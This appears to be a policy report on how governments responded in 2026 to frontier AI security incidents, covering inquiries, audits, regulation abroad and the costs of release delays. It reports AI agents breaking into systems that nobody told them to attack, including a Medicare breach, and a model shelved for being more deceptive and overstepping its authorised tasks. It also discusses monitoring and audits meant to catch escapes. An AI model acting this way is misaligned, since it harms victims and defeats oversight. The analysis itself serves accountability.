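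By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day searching old records for more incidents, and Kwon promised to notify victims immediately in future. The company would also monitor models more closely during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee that they would welcome a law requiring disclosure. Kwon said OpenAI had been trying to invent a standard for itself, and that society's representatives should make more of these decisions.

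In an October letter to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, the committee's leaders, one from each main party, recommended independent audits of AI companies. Auditors would have access to company systems and report risks and incidents to the government. The committee also wanted Australia's signals intelligence agency to get early access to new models from any company that trains frontier models in the country, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*.

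The government went further in November, when it accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review. It plans mandatory safety standards and a regulator that can test models and impose large penalties. It will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent serious harm by a model. Companies would have to report incidents within a set time, and those that reported promptly could expect some protection from penalties. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI had broken no current law and would probably face no consequences for the Medicare breach.

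OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the Medicare breach and at least another 29 to report it. A reporting deadline that ran from discovery could shorten only the second period. Shortening the first would require better monitoring, and Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí* reports that the regulator would oversee safety checks during development as well as after release. This would be harder to enforce against a company that trains its models in another country. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

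### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had taken its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the investigation was not purely a response to these incidents. Two weeks later, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas for documents. Axios reported that the subpoenas covered safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

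The FTC is relying on laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. These laws don't require a model to have been released, so the agency can ask about one that the public has never used. But it would still have to connect a company's conduct to consumers. That might be fairly easy if the company had advertised strong safeguards that didn't work, but it would be harder if a model had broken into a foreign government agency without exposing personal data.

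The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm caused by their products. He objected to treating AI as a person, arguing that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. That argument fits a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital, but nobody had told the OpenAI agent to break into Medicare. In that case, the FTC would have to decide whether the agent's developer took reasonable care.

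The FTC had announced no findings when it confirmed the investigation. Eight state attorneys general had already sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws the day before news of the subpoenas, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

### The accord of 29 September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is named after President Trump's preferred term for AI. He signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, is not listed as a signatory. CNA reported that on 3 December the White House and the companies, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI, set dates for the four commitments.

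| Commitment | What each company promises | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack into systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
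| External auditor | To have an outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The most important words in the accord are "during training and deployment", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If the companies keep this promise, they will watch for escapes while a model is still in development, a period that the June order's review does not cover.

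But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. In November the Associated Press noted that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance. Outsiders can use the December dates to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not to judge the auditor's competence.

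### What an auditor could check

An auditor could examine a case like the Medicare breach without judging whether the model is safe in general. The auditor could check whether the company recorded its agents' connections to outside websites, and whether an alarm went off when an agent entered a server. The auditor could then find out who saw the alarm, how quickly they stopped the agent, and when they told the victim.

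Reading a random sample of old runs would be much less useful. If a fraction *p* of runs involve an intrusion, the chance of finding none in *n* randomly chosen runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean runs, an auditor could therefore rule out only rates above about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. That would still allow up to a million intrusions in a billion runs, and OpenAI had billions to search. A better test would be to stage harmless escapes and count how many the company's monitoring catches.

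Under the accord, auditors are to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if those controls worked as designed. The companies will develop the standards together and are due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are in place. They can also restrict or drop an auditor, as they can any private evaluator.

Under the accord, an audit report that finds a failure goes to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. None of the four commitments requires the company to tell the government or the victim, or to stop training the model. A bad audit might still have consequences under other laws. The FTC could argue that a company deceived customers by publicly promising controls that it didn't maintain. The Justice Department has set up an AI task force whose work includes guidance on assessing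 companies' compliance programmes, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, and prosecutors might hold an ignored audit warning against a company. No published case has tested either the FTC argument or this use of audit warnings.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Its vice chairs are Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group must report to Trump within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Its charter includes the question of whether companies should be legally required to notify the government of breaches, hacks and attempts to get past safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence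 Force'*.

After Anthropic's visa and police incidents, Clayton demanded full openness and told the company to help the affected organisations. The task force said that notifying victims and repairing damage were obligations and that it would not tolerate delay, but it specified no penalties, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton said the public wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat". Yet he was still considering a mandatory reporting rule, which would be unnecessary if companies already had a general legal duty to report. In November Michael described progress on national reporting standards, but the task force had not published any.

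Critics doubt that the group has the right people. Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible role in it. Geller (2026) later reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts warned that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with the companies that run essential services. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, the four leaders built their careers mainly in law, finance and business, though Clayton also helped set up his law firm's cybersecurity practice. Representative Lori Trahan objected that Congress had not authorised the group.

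Joining would not by itself let CISA solve the problem. The administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. An industry source told Axios that companies were unsure whom to share threat information with (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). Still, CISA has working relationships that an advisory group would need time to build. House Democrats have proposed an AI security task force inside the agency. The White House instead made Clayton temporary head of ONCD in November, according to DiMolfetta's *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (2026). That should make it easier to coordinate the task force with the White House's cyber staff, but it leaves one official with three demanding jobs.

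### The case for voluntary controls

The administration argues that heavy regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said in an interview quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). He thought that leading the field would also make the dangers easier to deal with, particularly those from hostile countries. According to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" by the companies and that the Justice Department and other agencies could "rein things in" if necessary.

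Voluntary controls can also start sooner. The companies agreed to have auditors about three months after signing the accord, while Australia doesn't plan to introduce its legislation until 2027. Early audits could help legislators learn which controls work before making any compulsory.

The argument about China is weaker when it comes to reporting. A company can tell a hospital or a government agency about a break-in without slowing the development of its next model, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would accept such a duty in Australia. Clayton has pointed to risk management at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Reserve as examples of how AI oversight might develop through dialogue. But both can compel the firms they oversee. When Clayton ran the SEC, it brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions and obtained over $10 billion in penalties and surrendered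 profits, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

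## What other governments can do, and how US restrictions affect them

The companies that build the most capable AI models are in the United States and China, so most other governments depend on foreign firms. They can try to keep a dangerous model off their markets, but they can't make a foreign company supply a useful one. The European Union has a law on dangerous models, the United Kingdom relies on agreements with developers, and China requires companies to register AI services before the public can use them.

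| | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand information? | The European Commission | Nobody, under any law specific to frontier AI | The internet regulator and other agencies |
| Who can test a model? | The Commission or experts it appoints | UK AISI, if the developer agrees | Regulators, when a company registers a service |
| Who can stop a release? | The Commission, within the EU | No AI regulator | Regulators, by refusing to register the service |
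| Any use over cybersecurity? | Questions about security practices | Voluntary tests and public warnings | No known refusal over hacking ability |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for general-purpose AI models and adds duties for those with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the Act's threshold based on its capabilities.

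Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to reduce any systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware from attackers. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply, and signatories have to assess whether their models could help with offensive hacking.

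These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Suppose a developer starts selling a model in Europe, and independent researchers report that it can break into company networks unaided. The Commission could demand documents and test results under Article 91. If those weren't enough, Article 92 would let it test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer might have to provide source code. If the tests raised a serious and well-founded concern, the Commission could use Article 93 to tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

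A developer that ignored the Commission would risk a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A developer could challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts these published powers with the June order's classified threshold. A company dealing with the Commission knows what officials can ask for and where it can appeal. But the European procedure would probably take much longer than the Commerce directive, which took effect the day it arrived, and attackers could use the model in the meantime.

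The Act doesn't require the Commission to approve models before launch. The Act's duties apply mainly to models on the European market, so the Commission would have little power over a model that a company used only in its own California offices. The Act does cover open-weight models with systemic risk, which the American framework reportedly leaves out, but withdrawing one wouldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

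Developers may also not cooperate fully. According to RUSI, they are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. The code of practice asks for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it, which leaves room for argument about how much a developer has to provide.

In late August, a few weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the Commission asked developers about their security practices. It is not known to have restricted any model over hacking ability.

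### The United Kingdom

Britain funds its AI testers unusually well but has almost no legal power over the models they test. UK AISI spends about £66 million a year, according to reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. It gets models before release under voluntary agreements, so it can't compel a developer to provide one. If a test goes badly, it can warn the developer and the public but can't delay the launch.

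UK AISI's lack of legal power may help it get access to models, since developers have less to fear from a tester that can't fine them. The EU has stronger powers, but Britain has often seen American models earlier. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, says the institute is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

The governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the promise depended heavily on abilities that were hypothetical at the time but now exist. But the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

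Parliament has also had some difficulty questioning the testers. On 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, asking to arrange a meeting urgently. It had first requested one in July but received no confirmation until that week.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has focused on an international agreement. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on an AI compact when Britain leads it in 2027. His principles include independent verification of how companies develop AI. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he cited a letter in which UK AISI warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this. He also said there was evidence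 that AI had assisted a cyberattack that forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline in November.

The United States belongs to the G20, and President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Without his agreement, Britain could still pass a law requiring any company that sells a model there to hand over information and let UK AISI test it. A company that disliked the terms could keep its model out of the country, so the government would have to weigh stronger oversight against the risk of losing access to the model.

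### China

China's system is the closest of the three to licensing. In 2022 the government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it required public generative AI services to register and undergo a security assessment. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) says that officials meant this to be a light requirement but gradually began to withhold approval until a model satisfied them on safety and on "core socialist values". Loesel works for a free-market think tank and wants to dissuade Washington from copying China, so he has reason to emphasise the system's faults.

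The 2023 rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, and those that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must be assessed and registered. A company assesses its own chatbot and files the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard for these assessments lists 31 risks. Most concern content, such as text that undermines state power, discriminates against a group or infringes someone's rights. Regulators may refuse a service for other reasons, but there is no known case of them refusing one because of its hacking ability.

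Chinese officials haven't stopped companies from publishing capable open-weight models. Moonshot, for example, announced Kimi K3 in July and released its weights. UK AISI and CAISI found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks, and that it took over a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts. The release is only weak evidence of how Chinese officials would treat an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview, because they may have reviewed K3 privately and judged it safe enough, and they might treat a stronger model differently.

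China has strict rules on what companies do with the flaws they learn about. Since 2021, companies have had to report vulnerabilities in their own products to the industry ministry within two days of discovering them. If a model finds such a flaw and someone tells the Chinese manufacturer, the state should therefore find out soon afterwards, possibly before customers have a patch.

Some Chinese experts favour capability limits. The World Internet Conference review, written mainly by researchers at Chinese institutions, recommends testing models for dangerous capabilities before deployment when the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends setting thresholds in advance and having a way to shut a system down. The review doesn't represent any government's position, and its advice would become binding only if the rules changed.

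### India and other countries

Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference review had fairly stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy AI. The same was true of overseeing open-source models and sharing incident reports. Australia plans to give a new regulator power to test models.

India has so far responded to Mythos mostly as a defender. In April, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman discussed the threat to banks with the IT minister and told the banks' association to set up a joint system for responding to attacks. India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, had access to Mythos by November, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. The newspaper also reported that AI agents, which it identified as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, had gained unauthorised access to Indian firms' sensitive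 data.

CERT-In is running only small experiments with Mythos. A senior official explained the agency was wary of sending large amounts of sensitive data about government systems and critical infrastructure to a model on someone else's servers. A defender may therefore have access to a powerful model but be unwilling to use it where it would help most.

### How US restrictions reached allies

Suppose a Dutch water company was using Claude Fable 5 in June to rewrite the old software that controls its pumps. It would have lost the model partway through, on the night of 12 June. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. An American water company would also have lost Fable 5 that night, but only approved US organisations could later return to the less restricted Mythos 5.

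Allied governments have reason to care about US restrictions, because an agency that relies on a frontier AI model for its security work has a problem if another country can cut off access. In October, British AI minister Kanishka Narayan described two government trials of frontier AI that had found over 1,000 possible flaws, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The figure doesn't show how many were real or serious.

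The directive also conflicted with the administration's plan to get other countries to adopt American AI. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the directive encouraged governments that already wanted their own AI systems. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that some governments doubted they could depend on the United States. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits could help Chinese companies win foreign sales.

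Chinese models were already popular for other reasons, so it's hard to know how many customers American companies lost because of the directive. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face and that Singapore's national AI programme builds on it. Customers can download and adapt Qwen, which they can't do with a hosted American model, with or without US restrictions.

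### Whether allied testers can see American models

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations but did not give it to UK AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. De Zoete told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He also said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

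Later that month, Politico reported that ONCD had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior US official as saying, "This has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out." UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, so the official may have meant only that the US government should test models first. It isn't certain that the request explains what happened with Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic did say it was working with the US government to widen access.

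A government understandably wants to test a model before other governments do. If the model can break into software that American agencies use, officials would want to protect those agencies before anyone else learns how. But Britain is a close ally, and UK AISI publishes results without attack instructions. Keeping its testers out for long would also remove a useful second check on American companies, since UK AISI reported GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks in simulations.

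The administration soon let American developers give Britain early access again, the Telegraph reported on 11 October (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). Narayan confirmed the next day that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list them all, so it's unclear whether Anthropic had provided Mythos 5.1. OpenAI later said that the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*).

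Britain got this result through diplomacy, and the administration published no rule that would protect it. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping ministers talk to technology executives. When Bloomberg asked him how durable the arrangement was, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The framework is unpublished, and whether it limits sharing with foreign governments is unclear. Conner still listed this as an open question on 13 October, the day after Narayan's announcement. The administration might have changed the framework, made an exception for Britain or dropped a separate request. The Center for American Progress argues that the secrecy does not reassure American allies. Allies without Britain's contacts in Washington have particular reason to worry, because they can't look up what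 they are entitled to.

### Guaranteed access

Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence. They recommend combining several remedies, starting with negotiated guarantees of access. For example, the United States could promise that approved allied defenders would keep access to a model during a restriction, or at least get enough notice to finish urgent work.

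The Dutch water company would benefit from such a promise because it could keep using the best American models. The mechanism already exists, since Lutnick's second letter in June exempted named organisations, and he could have added allied hospitals, utilities and security agencies to the list. But the American government would be most tempted to break its promise in an emergency, when defenders would need it, and a later president might not honour it.

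Companies can also promise to challenge orders to suspend a service. RUSI cites Microsoft's pledge to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. The company would then argue its customers' case, but they could still lose the service before the court ruled. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June directive, was still waiting for a ruling when the restrictions ended.

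Guaranteed access wouldn't solve CERT-In's problem either, because the agency would still have to send its data outside. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore suggest that countries gain control over inference, the stage at which a trained model answers requests. An agency could run a model on its own machines and keep its data there, without training one from scratch.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

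Most agencies that want to do this will need an open-weight model, since the leading American companies rarely share the weights of their best models. Once the Dutch company has downloaded a copy, nobody can switch it off, and the company can use it without sending anyone a map of its network. The company still needs suitable hardware and people who can operate the model, which a small utility may have difficulty getting.

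The company would also get a weaker tool. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 recent flaws in Google's V8 software, Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for the previous best open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, the most serious result in the test. The best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

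The difference may be smaller than this for an ordinary defender. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, but the public versions refuse many security tasks, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its own break-in. K3's score also comes from one benchmark, so it isn't a reliable guide to every kind of defensive work.

Woodward and Rogoyski consider open-weight models more capable, but more politically exposed, than people usually assume. Many of the strongest ones are Chinese. If Beijing stopped developers from publishing new models, the water company could keep its copy, but the copy would gradually fall behind. The Dutch government might also object to Chinese software near its water supply, even if the company ran it on its own machines and checked all its output.

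### The cost of a national model

A country that trained its own frontier model would be less exposed to both governments' decisions. British defence and technology companies, including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK, have announced plans to help design what they call Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission has proposed a law to expand Europe's computing infrastructure for AI. RUSI doubts that such efforts will lead to full independence, but expects American restrictions to make them more popular.

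Keeping up would be extremely expensive. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a country that spent €1 billion to match this year's best model would need between €8 billion and €43 billion to match the best one three years later. They also say that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. Hiring enough specialists would also be difficult, since American companies want the same people.

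Countries could share the cost, and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend pooling resources regionally. Governments would then have to agree on who gets access first and who can restrict the model. Without clear rules, a small member of a European project might depend on France or Germany as it now does on the United States.

Many national projects have more modest aims. Latin America's Latam-GPT and Southeast Asia's SEA-LION, for example, are regional language models. They can be worthwhile without matching the best American systems, because a government might need a chatbot that handles local languages well. But they are unlikely to replace Mythos for an agency looking for zero-days.

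For most countries, training their own frontier model looks like a poor use of a security budget. Woodward and Rogoyski note that most successful break-ins still exploit basic failures, such as unpatched software and default passwords. The Dutch company might gain more from an engineer who installs updates promptly than from any new model. But basic precautions may not be enough for long. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in UK AISI's December test, the newest models found ways into a hardened network through weaknesses nobody had planted. A sensible plan would combine basic precautions with an open-weight model for confidential data and a negotiated right to use the best American models.

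### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit between Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to hold talks, which Washington called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported the agreement. The next exchange was due by November.

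In early July, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) listed emergency backchannels among the measures needed to address shared AI risks. According to the paper, the race between the two countries would make agreement on safety difficult, and unpredictable American policy was also discouraging wider cooperation.

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese electricity company. Chinese officials might think the US government had attacked them. Through the channel, US officials could tell them that the agent belonged to a private company, explain how to block it and confirm when the company had shut it down. Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe this, since a government that had launched a real attack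 could say the same thing.

American officials could pass on only what companies told them, and OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Chinese officials might find the intrusion and respond before a warning arrived.

The channel also doesn't give either government a say over what the other country's companies release. If a criminal used a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 to attack an American hospital, US officials could ask Beijing for help, but Moonshot would have no record of how the copy was used and no way to switch it off.

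## What security review costs in release time

The 2026 delays that outsiders can measure lasted from 13 days to 15 weeks. The US government caused the two shortest, and Anthropic chose the longer ones.

| Model | Held back | Length | Who decided | What changed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | From first staff use on 24 February to the launch of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June | 105 days | Anthropic | Selected defenders used the model, and Anthropic built safeguards for a public one |
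| Claude Fable 5 | 12 to 30 June, with public access back on 1 July | 18 days | Commerce Department | Anthropic trained a new classifier |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | 13 days | OpenAI, at the White House's request | CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI made changes it didn't describe |
| GPT-6 Astra | Rollout began in early September | No known delay | OpenAI | UK AISI tested it before release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, shelved on 28 September | Indefinite | OpenAI | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December |
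| Anthropic's next frontier model | Start of training moved from November to January | At least six weeks | Anthropic | More than 100 extra staff moved to safety work |

The table leaves out the White House's April objection to giving more organisations access to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic never said when it had planned to add them.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 are the only clear cases of the government holding back a model over its hacking ability. A more dangerous model wasn't necessarily delayed longer. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cyber risk, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. That rating was higher than GPT-5.6's, but the published accounts don't mention GPT-6 Astra missing a launch date.

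Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI shelved the model because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. The model was also less likely to give up on hard tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised actions. The decision has some bearing on cybersecurity because such a model might break into a system that nobody asked it to attack. OpenAI cancelled the launch a day before its annual developer conference, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

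Dario Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back for four months for safety (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). Four months is an upper limit on the delay caused by security review, because part of that time would have gone on ordinary testing anyway. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) argues that a shortage of computing power probably influenced the decision too. Anthropic's chat service had been up 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days, with about 27 hours of downtime.

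Anthropic announced on 30 November a six-week delay to pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, which doesn't postpone a finished product. The company also said it had separately paused the general release of some new frontier models until it could improve its classifiers against misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on all three measures but treats the six weeks as a release delay, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the training delay from the paused releases. The paused releases are closer to a security review than the training delay is, but Amodei doesn't name the models or give dates in the passage Johnson quotes.

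### Thirty days of a seven-week lead

Epoch AI's index of model capability combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Between February 2024 and June 2026, a model that reached the top stayed there for a median of about 49 days. A 30-day review would take up about 61% of that time.

Suppose a developer has finished a model that would lead for 49 days before a rival's next model overtook it. If the developer delays its release by *a* days and the rival delays by *b* days, the lead lasts 49 − (*a* − *b*) days. If only the developer waits 30 days, its lead shrinks to 19 days. If both wait 30 days, the lead is still 49 days, but customers get both models 30 days later.

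A lone developer would have lost 29% of a typical lead under the fourteen-day limit that some in the industry wanted. It would have lost the entire lead under the draft order's ninety days, and its rival would have overtaken the model before it came out.

In June, both leading companies were delayed at nearly the same time. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days and GPT-5.6 was in limited preview for 13, so the delays differed by five days, about a tenth of a typical lead. A review that covers every leading developer would likewise affect their ranking less than the 61% figure suggests. The June order can't guarantee equal treatment, because a developer can decline the review and launch immediately.

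Seven weeks is also only the median, so half the leads were shorter. A thirty-day wait by one company would wipe out a 25-day lead. But customers don't all change supplier on the day a new model tops an index, so a company that lost the top place for a month wouldn't necessarily lose a month's sales.

A thirty-day review may also delay a release by less than thirty days. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) notes that developers plan launches months ahead and already schedule extra testing for their most capable systems. If a company needs three weeks for its own final tests and gives the government the same model when those tests begin, the review adds nine days.

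These waits accumulate if the developer can't use the finished model to build the next one in the meantime. The next model then starts late as well, and the third could be as much as ninety days late. If engineers can keep using the model, every release is thirty days late, but the interval between releases stays the same. Anthropic is trying a mild form of the restriction on internal use by waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

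### What developers and investors lost

Anthropic depends heavily on new models. In the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, it told investors that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. More than 80% of its revenue in one quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

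No company has published what a release delay cost it, but a hypothetical example can show the possible scale. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. If a new model would have raised that by a tenth, a thirty-day delay would have put off about $550 million in sales. The permanent loss would have been smaller, because some customers would have bought later.

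The effect of the June shutdown is hard to see in Anthropic's accounts. Almost all of the shutdown fell in the second quarter, when revenue was 1,368% higher than a year earlier, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Revenue also grew 145% from the first quarter. First-half revenue was about $16.3 billion, which implies that quarterly revenue rose from roughly $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion.

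Growth then slowed to 45% in the third quarter. The shutdown might have contributed by sending customers elsewhere, but the blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives other reasons, including complaints about several Claude models and strong competition from GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than four days when it went offline, and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Amodei has claimed larger losses from the delays he chose. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi quotes him as writing that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". Amodei gave no sum in that passage, and the statement makes the company look responsible. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi accepts that delaying Mythos was among the decisions that cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks other considerations partly forced several of them.

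Investors had a new risk to consider in June because Anthropic had just filed confidentially to list its shares. The cloud analyst David Linthicum warned of a "chilling effect" on research and thought OpenAI might hesitate to ship its next model (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public less than a month later. A contract for betting on Anthropic's value before the listing fell 3.7% after the shutdown (Feedbagel, *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*), but only about $8.6 million was at stake.

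*How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), by FutureSearch, gives the most detailed estimate. The firm's forecasts of Anthropic's revenue and most likely valuation hardly changed after the order. But its low estimate of the company's value 90 days after listing fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, and its estimated chance of a listing by 21 May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%. When the Commerce Department lifted the order, the low estimate recovered to about $720 billion. These are one firm's forecasts, but they fit what happened next. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after a sale that raised a record $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

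Anthropic listed the June restrictions as a business risk in its prospectus, warning that similar action could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The warning of possible "material revenue losses" was about separate measures the government took against Anthropic in February.

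### What customers and smaller firms lost

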